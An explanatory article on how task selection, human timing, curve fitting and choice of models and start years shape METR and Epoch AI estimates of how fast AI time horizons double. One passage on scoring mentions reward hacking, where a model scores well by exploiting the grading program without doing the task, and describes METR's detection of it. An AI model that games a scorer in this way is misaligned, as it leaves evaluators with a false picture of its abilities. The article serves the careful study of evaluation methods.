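# How Measurement Choices Shape Estimates of the Speed of AI Progress

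## How a capability trend is measured, and which choices the measuring group makes

Research groups estimate the speed of AI progress by testing successive AI models on a set of tasks and fitting a trend to the results. The most quoted estimates come from two organisations, METR and Epoch AI. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, that split off from another AI safety organisation in 2023 to evaluate leading AI models as an outside party. Private philanthropies provide most of its money, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash, The Indian Express reported in *How do you measure an AI boom?* Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on AI, including results on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. It combines many of these results into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities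 Index (ECI).

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that an AI model has an estimated 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. The doubling time is how long it takes for the time horizon of leading AI models to double. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and estimated a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, for AI models from 2019 to early 2025. METR's current headline estimate is 3.6 months, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published in November.

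The hours in a two-hour horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not how long an AI model works alone. AI models usually need a fraction of the human time on tasks they complete.

METR had to choose among several defensible options at nearly every step from the first task to the final doubling time. The 207-day figure is a good example to trace through these steps.

### From tasks to a time horizon

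Kwa and colleagues began by assembling 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Ninety-seven come from HCAST and take from one minute to 30 hours. One of these, a 56-minute task, requires working out from examples how to convert data between two formats and writing a script to do it. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are eight-hour research engineering problems in machine learning.

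METR made several choices before it ran any AI model. It limited the tasks to software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It wanted self-contained tasks that a program can score, which excludes much of what people do at work. It also chose how hard to make them. In a note on METR's website nine months after publication, one of the paper's main authors wrote that the group mostly builds tasks that AI models cannot do yet but might manage in one or two years. He acknowledged that some selection bias could remain even though the designers try to make the tasks equally fair to people and AI models. METR has since replaced the task suite twice, with TH1.1 in January 2026 and TH2 in November.

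METR then assigned each task a length, based on how long it takes a person. It paid baseliners, professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, to make timed attempts at the tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to a few very slow ones. The ordinary arithmetic mean would have made the times about 25% longer, according to the note on METR's site. The average excludes failed attempts, and only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. For 21 tasks, METR had no human attempt to use, so researchers estimated the length. A different pool of baseliners would also have given different times, since the best engineers work faster and people who already know a project work faster still.

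The AI models then take the same tasks. METR connects each one to a scaffold, a program that supplies tools and passes the results of each action back to the AI model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts its measurements, describes the procedure as of September 2026. Staff first try the AI model on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then start six independent runs of each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in total, each with a limit on time and on the amount of text the AI model may process. (Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task.) A poor scaffold or a tight limit would make a capable AI model look weaker than it is.

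METR scores every run as a pass or a fail. Many tasks naturally suit this, but some give a score on a continuous scale, so METR has to choose a passing score. For HCAST tasks, it is the target score that the baseliners were also trying to reach. For RE-Bench, it is the average score of human attempts that lasted seven to nine hours. METR also looks for reward hacking, in which an AI model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring program without doing the task. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score.

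With outcomes and human times in hand, METR fits a curve for each AI model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the AI model completes a given task, and t is the time the task takes a human. The fit estimates two numbers for each AI model, its 50% time horizon h and a slope β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, log h − log t is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the fitted probability of success is 50%.

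With β = 1 and natural logarithms, the formula reduces to p = h/(h + t). An AI model with a horizon of 60 minutes would then have a 60/75, or 80%, chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 60/300, or 20%, chance of completing a four-hour task. With β = 2 the curve is steeper and the chances become 94% and 6%, although the horizon is still 60 minutes.

The curve uses human time as its only measure of task difficulty, but tasks that take humans similar amounts of time can differ widely in difficulty for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR looked at its results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it had succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore describes an average over tasks, and a different sample of two-hour tasks could change it considerably.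 To limit the influence of near-duplicates, METR groups related tasks into families and weights each task in proportion to one over the square root of its family's size.

Epoch AI calculates the ECI from AI models' benchmark scores, without using data on how long tasks take humans. It uses a form of item-response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together.

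### From time horizons to a doubling time

The horizon of a single AI model measures a level of capability. To estimate the trend, Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of 12 leading AI models against their release dates and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in 2025. That is a more than 3,000-fold increase, or nearly 12 doublings. The slope of the line through all 12 models gives the doubling time of 207 days.

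The measuring group also decides which AI models count as leading ones, which year the trend line starts in, and whether the right shape is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means steady exponential growth. The dates took some judgement too. The original GPT-3 was no longer available for testing, so METR tested a close substitute and plotted it at GPT-3's release date. METR does not test every model, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable ones. In September 2026, the list still had no values for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

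Kwa and colleagues gave the doubling time a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They calculated it by bootstrapping, which here meant redrawing the data at random 10,000 times (first task families, then tasks, then runs) and recalculating the doubling time from each draw. The interval reflects uncertainty from the particular tasks and runs sampled. It does not account for how the result might change with other kinds of task or other baseliners, or for error in the human times.

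### Why some choices move the trend and others do not

A little algebra sorts the choices. Let T be the release date in days and D the true doubling time. Steady exponential growth then means

log₂ h = a + T/D

where a is a constant. The slope is 1/D: after D days the logarithm to base 2 has risen by one, and the horizon has doubled.

Suppose first that METR's method makes every horizon too long by the same factor c. The measured horizon is H = c·h, and

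log₂ H = (a + log₂ c) + T/D

A choice that multiplies every horizon by the same factor raises the trend line on a log scale without changing its slope. Using the arithmetic mean for human times would have roughly this effect. If it raised the estimated length of every task by 25%, every horizon would grow by 25% and the doubling time would remain 207 days. This is also why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than the horizon of any one AI model. If their sample happened to contain unusually hard tasks, all the horizons would be too short by a similar proportion.

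Suppose instead that the error depends on length, so that H = c·h^k. Then

log₂ H = (log₂ c + k·a) + k·T/D

and the measured doubling time is D/k. With k = 1.25, a true doubling time of 207 days would appear as 166.

Errors in human times directly affect this result. If METR recorded c·t^k instead of every true human time t, the logistic curve would fit the outcomes exactly as well as before, with c·h^k replacing h and β/k replacing β. The mistake would not show up in the AI models' successes and failures, so only better timing of people could reveal it.

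Such an error distorts the doubling time less when it builds up over a wider range of task lengths. Suppose METR timed one-hour tasks correctly but rated 16-hour tasks at twice their real length. An AI model that improved from one hour to 16 would go through four doublings, but METR would count five, making the doubling time 20% too short. If the same twofold error built up over the full range of the suite, where the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, METR would count 14.3 doublings instead of 13.3, making the doubling time only 7% too short. This wide range is the basis for the argument, in the note on METR's site, that timing errors which grow with task length hardly affect the long-run figure.

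He also reports an objection from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that the argument does not answer. Most of the longer tasks have no human attempts, so their lengths are estimates. If the estimates are wrong only for those tasks, early AI models keep their correct horizons while recent ones get distorted horizons, and the trend line bends. Overestimating the lengths would make steady growth look like an acceleration in 2025, and underestimating them would hide a real acceleration. When METR (2026) announced TH1.1 in January, it disclosed that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

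*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside check, supports the algebra within limits. It repeated METR's analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The check is a pseudonymous forum post, and AI wrote nearly all of its code, so the exact figures deserve some caution. It also lacked the data to rule out that METR put stronger baseliners on the harder tasks. If METR did, those baseliners would have finished faster than the baseliners on easy tasks would have, so the long tasks would look shorter than they should, k would be below one, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the one METR measured.

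### What the difference amounts to in days

Forecasters use the doubling time to estimate when AI models will handle much longer projects. Kwa and colleagues chose a project length of one working month, or 167 hours. Based on their own trend, they expected AI models to reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

An increase from 16 hours, the longest horizon that METR considered reliable with TH1.1, to 167 hours is a factor of 10.4, or about 3.4 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, that takes about 700 days. METR's January 2026 announcement also gave a doubling time of 89 days for AI models since 2024, which reduces the wait to about 300 days. With the November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months, the wait is roughly a year. The longest and shortest waits differ by more than a year solely because of the doubling time used.

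The starting horizon also affects such a date, because every factor of two in it moves the date by one doubling time. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, attributes the wide interval to a shortage of tasks that the model could not solve, without which METR could hardly set an upper limit. He concludes that the acceleration of those months might be a statistical artifact. At the 89-day doubling time, reaching a horizon of one working month would take about five doublings, or some 440 days, from 5 hours, and 1.3 doublings, or about 120 days, from 66 hours.

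One forecast from inside METR ran into both problems within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019, a little under two doublings a year, implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median guess to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was then 12 hours, already within one doubling of her year-end figure. Cotra did not take that estimate literally, because its interval was so wide, but by early March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative.

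## Re-fitting the same data: success thresholds and curve shapes

METR publishes the outcomes of its runs and how long each task takes humans, so anyone can recalculate the horizons with a different success threshold or curve. Both METR staff and outside researchers have done so. Because the tasks, times and runs stay the same, any change in the result comes from the analysis.

### From a 50% horizon to an 80% horizon

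METR made 50% its main threshold because it is the easiest success rate to estimate reliably, as Ord (2025) notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Many uses of AI need a higher one, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which it reads off the same fitted curve. The logistic function σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is ln 4, because 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. Setting β(log h − log t) equal to ln 4 and solving for t gives

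80% horizon = h·(1/4)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β the slope of the AI model's curve. With β = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A shallower curve (a smaller β) makes the gap wider.

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 note by Alexander Barry of METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Its tables imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The ratio between the two is about 10.3, so β is ln 4 / ln 10.3, or about 0.6. On that curve, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task, a 91% chance at 15 minutes and a 37% chance at 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

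A reader could fairly say that this AI model handles 12-hour tasks or 70-minute tasks, depending on the success rate required. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in response to alarm that Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure. He calls 50% a low bar and complains that a chart based on it leaves out reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. At 80%, he argues, the same tasks still leave plenty of room to measure further progress.

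Marcus is right about the level, and METR does have many more tasks around the 80% horizon of an hour or two than it has at 16 hours. But the 80% horizon is no more robust than the 50% horizon. When Barry fitted other reasonable curves to the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

### Why both thresholds gave the same doubling time

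Marcus also observes that the 80% chart has the same general shape as the 50% chart. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days for the 50% horizons. In the first version of the paper, which Ord quotes, the doubling times were 213 days at 80% and 212 days at 50%.

Taking logarithms of the formula above explains the agreement:

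log₂(80% horizon) = log₂ h − 2/β

The 80% horizon is therefore 2/β doublings below the 50% horizon. If β is the same for every AI model, that gap is constant and the two doubling times are equal. They are nearly equal in the 2025 paper, which means that β did not drift much across its AI models between 2019 and 2025. This near-equality is weak independent evidence about reliability, because METR fits one curve per AI model and reads both horizons from it.

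The agreement fails when β changes with release date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 1. From that model to Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, the 50% horizon doubled 3.6 times and the 80% horizon only 2.2 times, implying doubling times of a little over three months and a little over five months.

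Two AI models are weak evidence of a trend, and METR measured them on different versions of its suite. Still, progress that year looks much faster when measured by 50% horizons than by 80% horizons. This gap reflects a real lag in reliability only if the shallow curve for Claude Opus 4.6 is real, and Barry's results give reason to doubt that.

### A constant rate of failure

Ord proposed a simpler curve with a mechanism behind it. Suppose an AI model has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time that a task contains. Its chance of success then declines like the number of surviving atoms in a radioactive sample:

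p = (1/2)^(t/h)

The 50% horizon h is the AI model's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an AI model that completes half of one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks. Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that an AI model fails the whole task if it fails any one of them and cannot recover.

This curve has no separate slope parameter, so the ratio between any two horizons is fixed. The 80% horizon, for example, is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. Halving the failure rate doubles every horizon, so all thresholds share one doubling time. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 80% and 99% horizons would reach any given length about one year and about four years, respectively, after the 50% horizon.

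Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured ratio was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.322 given the noise. He drew his curve over METR's results for six AI models and judged that it fit about as well overall as METR's logistic curve, better for some models and worse for others. His curve has one parameter per AI model, while METR's has two. He called the result suggestive and asked for a formal statistical comparison.

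Claude Opus 4.6 is much further from the prediction, with a ratio of about 0.10. The Weibull curve, one of Barry's alternatives, is common in studies of survival times and has an extra parameter, k, that lets the failure rate change with task length. When k = 1, the rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The horizons in Barry's tables imply a k of about 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6, which means its failure rate per minute of human time falls steeply as tasks get longer.

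Ord had already suggested one possible cause, which is that some tasks are easier per minute than others. Each task could then have a constant failure rate while the average success rate declines more slowly than an exponential, because the easy tasks would supply most of the successes at long lengths. He suggested that a similar mixture, of people with different abilities, could explain the results of METR's human baseliners. Their success rate fell to 50% at about an hour and a half but was still above 20% at 12 hours, where a constant failure rate predicts about 6%. Another possibility is that people are better than AI models at correcting earlier mistakes.

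The curves differ greatly at high success rates. For a 50% horizon of 12 hours, Ord's curve gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while the logistic curve with β = 0.6 gives about 20 seconds. Kwa and colleagues said they could not confidently measure horizons at success rates such as 95%, so neither number is very reliable.

### Tasks of equal length and unequal difficulty

Jonas Moss made a different criticism, centred on variation between tasks, in a February 2026 forum post. Most of the post is about the shape of the trend, but he also argued that METR's 80% horizons are too long by an order of magnitude. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) cite the post in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

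He distinguished two meanings of an 80% horizon. It could be the task length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it completes 80% of all tasks of that length. The second is shorter, and it is the one someone needs to know before giving the model a randomly chosen task.

For example, suppose an AI model attempts three one-hour tasks and has an 80% chance of success on the middle one. If its odds are 16 times worse on the hard task and 16 times better on the easy one, its chances on those are 20% and 98%. Its average success rate is then 66%, so an hour is too long to be its 80% horizon in the second sense. The average is below 80% because the hard task is 60 points below the middle one, while the easy task can be at most 20 points above it. If the chance on the middle task is 50%, the differences cancel (6%,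 50% and 94% average to 50%), so the distinction hardly matters for the main horizon.

Moss estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times longer. He calculated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon in the second sense was less than one minute, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes.

The distinction is sound, but METR's published figures probably do not contain an error of that size. METR fits its curve to the runs on all tasks, so variation among tasks of the same length already flattens the curve and lowers the 80% horizon. Barry also used local regression, which assumes no particular curve. It estimates the success rate at each length from the tasks closest to that length, and therefore averages over easy and hard tasks directly. For Claude Opus 4.6, this method put the 80% horizon at about 67 minutes, almost the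 same as the logistic curve, whereas a tenfold error should have shown up as a difference between the two. Most of Barry's other fits moved the 80% horizon up.

### A mistake in the fit, and its repair

Barry wrote his note after METR found an error in its own calculation. METR estimates h and β by maximum likelihood, choosing the curve that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. Until March 3, 2026, its software also subtracted a penalty proportional to β². Such penalties, known as regularisation, are meant to keep estimates from taking extreme values when data are scarce, but this one made every curve slightly too shallow.

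A shallower curve raises the 50% horizons of strong models and lowers those of weak ones. The curve still has to match the success rates where most of the data lie, so flattening it effectively rotates it around a point near the middle of the suite. Strong models reach 50% to the right of that point, among the longest tasks, and weak models reach it to the left, so the rotation moves both crossings further from the middle. The 80% horizons generally came out too short.

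Removing the regularisation penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had tested several strengths of regularisation and found that the trend was not sensitive to them. That finding was reasonable when the longest horizon was 110 minutes. As horizons approached the lengths of the longest tasks in the suite, fewer longer tasks remained to constrain the fitted curve, and the strength of regularisation began to affect the estimates.

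Even so, a 20% reduction is only about a third of a doubling. Over the nearly 12 doublings of the original trend, an error that grew to that size would shorten the estimated doubling time by less than 3%. Two years at METR's 89-day pace contain about eight doublings, so correcting the same error would lengthen the doubling time to roughly 93 days.

### How failures on easy tasks lengthen the 50% horizon

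Even after the repair, the logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail trivial ones. Maximum likelihood scores each run by the logarithm of the probability that the curve assigned to its outcome, so one failure at a predicted 99.9% success rate lowers the score as much as ten failures at a predicted 50%. These failures therefore pull the fit toward a shallower curve, which predicts more failures on short tasks. But a shallower curve also predicts more successes on very long tasks, and METR has no tasks above 30 hours to test that prediction.

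Barry showed the effect by replacing every failure of Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success and refitting the curve. This made the AI model's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. No other AI model's 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because Claude Opus 4.6 had the horizon closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

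He then tried about ten other fits. One caps the chance of success at 99.5%, so even the easiest task has at least a 0.5% chance of failure. Another uses a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% much more slowly than the logistic curve. Some minimise squared errors, which limits how much any single unexpected result can affect the fit, and others follow the observed success rates without a fixed formula. One keeps the logistic curve but gives every AI model the same slope. The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.6; the values marked "about" are roughly reconstructed from Barry's percentages.

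| Fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic with its own slope (METR's method after the repair) | 11 h 59 min | about 70 min |
| The same, with success capped at 99.5% | about 11 h 15 min | about 77 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h 10 min | about 68 min |
| Logistic with one slope for all AI models | about 8 h 20 min | about 96 min |

The alternatives lowered 50% horizons for recent AI models by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. Nearly all of the reasonable changes Barry examined lowered recent 50% horizons, so METR's standard method gives estimates at the high end of the plausible range for these horizons. The shifts are small compared with the sampling error. A 35% reduction would put Claude Opus 4.6 at just under eight hours, inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours that Lee discusses. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) put the usual error bars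 at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent AI models.

The choice of curve affects the trend because it changes the estimates for recent AI models more than those for older ones. A 35% reduction at the recent end alone is about 0.6 of a doubling. Over the eight doublings in the previous example, this would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to about 96, which is too little to explain the difference between 89 days and the long-run figure of 207.

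### The case for a shared slope

To compare the fits, Barry tested how well each one predicted results it had not been fitted to. For every AI model, he removed each family of related tasks in turn, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the success rates on the missing family. Leaving out single tasks would have been too easy a test, because a near-duplicate would often have remained in the data.

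The logistic curve with a shared slope did best, both by squared error and by likelihood. Barry also tried intermediate versions that pulled each AI model's slope part of the way toward the average. Predictions improved as the pull grew stronger and were best when all the slopes were equal. The differences between AI models' fitted slopes therefore seem to be mostly noise, at least for predicting success on new tasks from the same suite. The Weibull curve, the capped version and METR's own fit did worse than the shared-slope curve but about as well as each other, so the data give little reason to prefer any one of the three.

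This result affects how to interpret the year in which 80% horizons appeared to fall behind. Under a shared slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every AI model, about a fifth judging by the figures for Claude Opus 4.6. The two horizons then have the same doubling time by construction, so a separate 80% chart adds no information about the trend. The tenfold gap between the two horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 would be largely due to noise in its individually fitted slope. The shared slope could still hide a real difference in reliability between AI models if METR's suite is too small to reveal one.

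### Converting human time into difficulty for AI

All the logistic fits assume that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. If so, going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks should be as large a step for an AI model as going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

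Taking the logistic curve with a shared slope as their baseline, they replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function f:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

Here α is an AI model's ability, and β is the same for all models. The function f converts human time into difficulty. It is a spline, a smooth curve made from several polynomial pieces, and Nguyen and Fithian required only that it never decrease as tasks get longer. Barry had tried a separate spline for each AI model, but this did not improve on the baseline. Sharing one spline lets the results of all 26 AI models determine its shape.

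Their second fit applies item-response theory. Each task's difficulty equals f at its human time, plus one deviation for its family and another for the task itself. Nguyen and Fithian average over these deviations to calculate the success rate at a given length, so their horizons have the meaning that Moss preferred. They also allow for AI models' tendency to pass or fail the same task consistently. If repeated runs were independent, the baseline would predict identical outcomes across all runs for about 60% of pairs of an AI model and a task. The actual share is 83%. Eight runs of one task therefore provide much less information than eight independent results, so the fit gives them less weight.

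Both fits predicted held-out task families better than the baseline on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures, which combined four ways of scoring predictions with three ways of weighting tasks. The advantage came largely from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For most individual AI models, the data were too noisy to confirm an improvement. All three curves almost coincided for the strongest AI models, so the new fits change the middle of METR's chart but leave its recent end nearly unchanged.

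The reason is that f is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI models, while outside it difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. An AI model that becomes good enough for two-minute tasks therefore needs only a small gain in ability to manage half-hour ones, which increases its horizon fifteenfold, or by almost four doublings. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

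This affects METR's published horizons less than horizons calculated with the spline, so it undermines a trend drawn through METR's values less than it would seem to, even though such a trend treats equal multiples as equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian took the abilities α from their second fit, which come from each AI model's performance on the whole suite, and rescaled them with two constants chosen to match the logarithms of METR's horizons. The result was nearly identical to METR's chart (R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). The new horizons matched it less closely.

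METR's straight-line assumption evidently smooths over the flat stretch. METR's published horizons behave like a scale of general ability on the suite, expressed in human time. Equal multiples on the chart then represent roughly equal gains in ability, but in the flat stretch an AI model's published horizon can differ substantially from the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Ability on this scale can also be interpreted without a success threshold, because under a shared slope, a given gain in α multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor. Barry's figures imply a slope of about 0.84, so each doubling of the horizon multiplies those odds by about 2^0.84, or 1.8. Steady exponential growth in METR's horizons is therefore equivalent to steady exponential growth in these odds.

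### What a new curve cannot correct

Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions that a time horizon should meet before readers treat it as a measure of capability. They examine whether human time predicts difficulty for AI and whether that relationship is the same along the whole scale. They assume the other three: that the tasks represent real work, that a single number can describe each task's difficulty and each AI model's ability, and that human time means the same thing for every task and is measured well.

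A spline bends to fit errors in the human times, so it is no better than the logistic curve at exposing them. The flat stretch could mean that half-hour tasks are no harder for AI than two-minute ones, or that the recorded times in that range are too noisy to separate easy tasks from hard ones. Barry considers noise in the human times the least certain part of the calculation.

Testing on held-out families has a similar limit. The families all come from METR's suite, so the test shows only which curve better predicts results on the kind of tasks METR builds. Barry thinks the selection of tasks matters more than any choice of curve, and one of his checks supports this. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%.

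The data include no outcomes for tasks longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising linearly with task length beyond that point. If difficulty levelled off again among longer tasks, horizons could rise sharply with little improvement in ability. If it rose steeply, horizons would stall even while AI models continued to improve.

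## Re-fitting the same data: which AI models and which years are counted

Estimating an AI model's time horizon doesn't require its release date. Nguyen and Fithian use release dates only to place each model on the chart, and they do not challenge the exponential growth in their re-fit. The dates matter when METR fits a line to the points, because the line's slope depends on the year it starts in and the models it includes.

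### Doubling times by starting year

When METR introduced TH1.1 in January 2026, it gave doubling times for three starting years. The last column below converts each doubling time D, in days, into yearly growth with the formula 2^(365/D).

| Line starts in | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | none given | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 107 to 161 days | 6.9-fold (4.8 to 10.6) |
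| 2024 | 88.6 days | none given | 17-fold |

The fastest and most quoted figure has no interval. For the trend line since 2019, the closest substitute is the interval from the older TH1 suite, which is 162 to 223 days for the same period.

Moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half. ErnestScribbler's changes to the human times never moved it by as much as 10%. The new tasks in TH1.1 account for only part of the difference between starting years, because the doubling times on TH1 also get shorter as the start gets later: 196, 165 and 109 days. METR's November 2026 figure from Kinniment and colleagues, 3.6 months or about 110 days, lies between the last two rows of the table.

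If horizons had grown at a constant rate without noise, all three lines would have the same slope. Much of the difference comes from slow growth in 2023 and early 2024. On TH1.1, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, the November 2023 version has 3.6, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has about 5. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached 320 minutes in November 2025. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 6.5 times in 986 days, or once every 151 days. Starting from GPT-4o instead removes 14 months but only half a doubling, which leaves 6 doublings in 560 days, or one every 93 days.

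These early horizons also lie in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where horizons depend heavily on the choice of fit. If GPT-4o's true horizon were half the published value, the doubling time would be 80 days instead of 93, and if it were twice the published value, the doubling time would be 112 days.

### Picking the start after seeing the chart

An analyst who chooses the starting year after looking at the chart will tend to start the line where it seems to bend upward, usually at a run of low points. Some of those points are low by chance, so the line is too steep. The usual confidence interval does not correct for this, because it assumes the starting year was fixed before anyone saw the data.

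A simple example gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose horizons really double every 207 days, or 1.76 times a year, and each AI model misses the line by an independent random amount of typically half a doubling. With n AI models spread evenly over L years, the standard error of the slope is about

0.5·√12/(L·√n)

doublings a year. For 12 AI models over six years, this is 0.08. For seven AI models over two years it is 0.33, so about one time in 40 the short line would show a doubling time of 150 days or less although nothing had changed. Trying several starts and keeping the steepest line makes such a result more likely.

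Even so, a doubling time of 88.6 days is 4.1 doublings a year, about seven standard errors above the old rate in this example. Independent noise and a favorably chosen start date could exaggerate an acceleration, but they could hardly produce one that large. An error shared across recent AI models, such as wrong lengths for the longest tasks, could produce one because it does not average out.

AI models released after someone proposes an acceleration provide a fairer test of it. Kwa and colleagues had already suggested in 2025 that growth might have sped up in 2024, partly because o3, the newest AI model in their paper, lay above the long-run line (p = 0.006). On TH1, the horizon rose from 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, a doubling every 137 days. Ending the comparison instead at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was released five days before Claude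 Opus 4.5 and had a horizon of 173 minutes, gives a doubling every 247 days, slower than the long-run trend. Starting from o3 also makes later growth look slower, because o3 had an unusually long horizon for its release date.

Estimates fitted to each calendar year separately are no more stable. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He had thought there was a reasonable case for much faster growth in 2025, with horizons reaching eight hours by August, but judged that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps. For AI models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 143 days, about six weeks shorter than Greenblatt's estimate for the same year.

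### Only AI models at the frontier

METR's trend lines include only AI models that were at the frontier when they came out. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), METR and Epoch AI have both by default counted an AI model only if it scored strictly higher than every earlier release. This rule suits measuring how fast the best AI models improve, but it leaves out small, cheap models that were not meant to set records and strong ones that narrowly missed doing so. For example, it excludes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a horizon of 122 minutes on TH1 in September 2025, because GPT-5 had reached 138 minutes the month before. Their confidence intervals, 59 to 252 minutes and 68 to 281 minutes, largely overlap.

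Noise can therefore determine which AI models count. A model whose horizon is overestimated by chance can set a record and exclude a later model that is actually better, so on average the records lie somewhat above the true frontier. This error grows with measurement noise. Recent horizons have had some of the widest intervals, so the rule probably makes the recent trend look slightly too steep.

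Epoch AI tried other ways of choosing the points. One used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. Another used the best available score on each day, and a third drew straight lines between successive records, so that a company could not make progress look faster just by releasing AI models more often. Epoch AI's main conclusion, that growth in METR's horizons had accelerated, held with all of these methods.

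The rule leaves few data points. METR had TH1 horizons for 33 AI models, 17 of which were at the frontier on release. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 for TH1.1, including 11 of the 17 frontier models. Two of those 11 are the GPT-4 versions from 2023, so about nine determine the slope since 2024.

METR could not re-test some of the other 19 because companies had withdrawn them. It tested the first GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks shortly before they became unavailable. These gaps depend on a model's age rather than its score, so they don't obviously bias the trend up or down. But they leave fewer early data points, so each remaining one has more influence on the fitted line.

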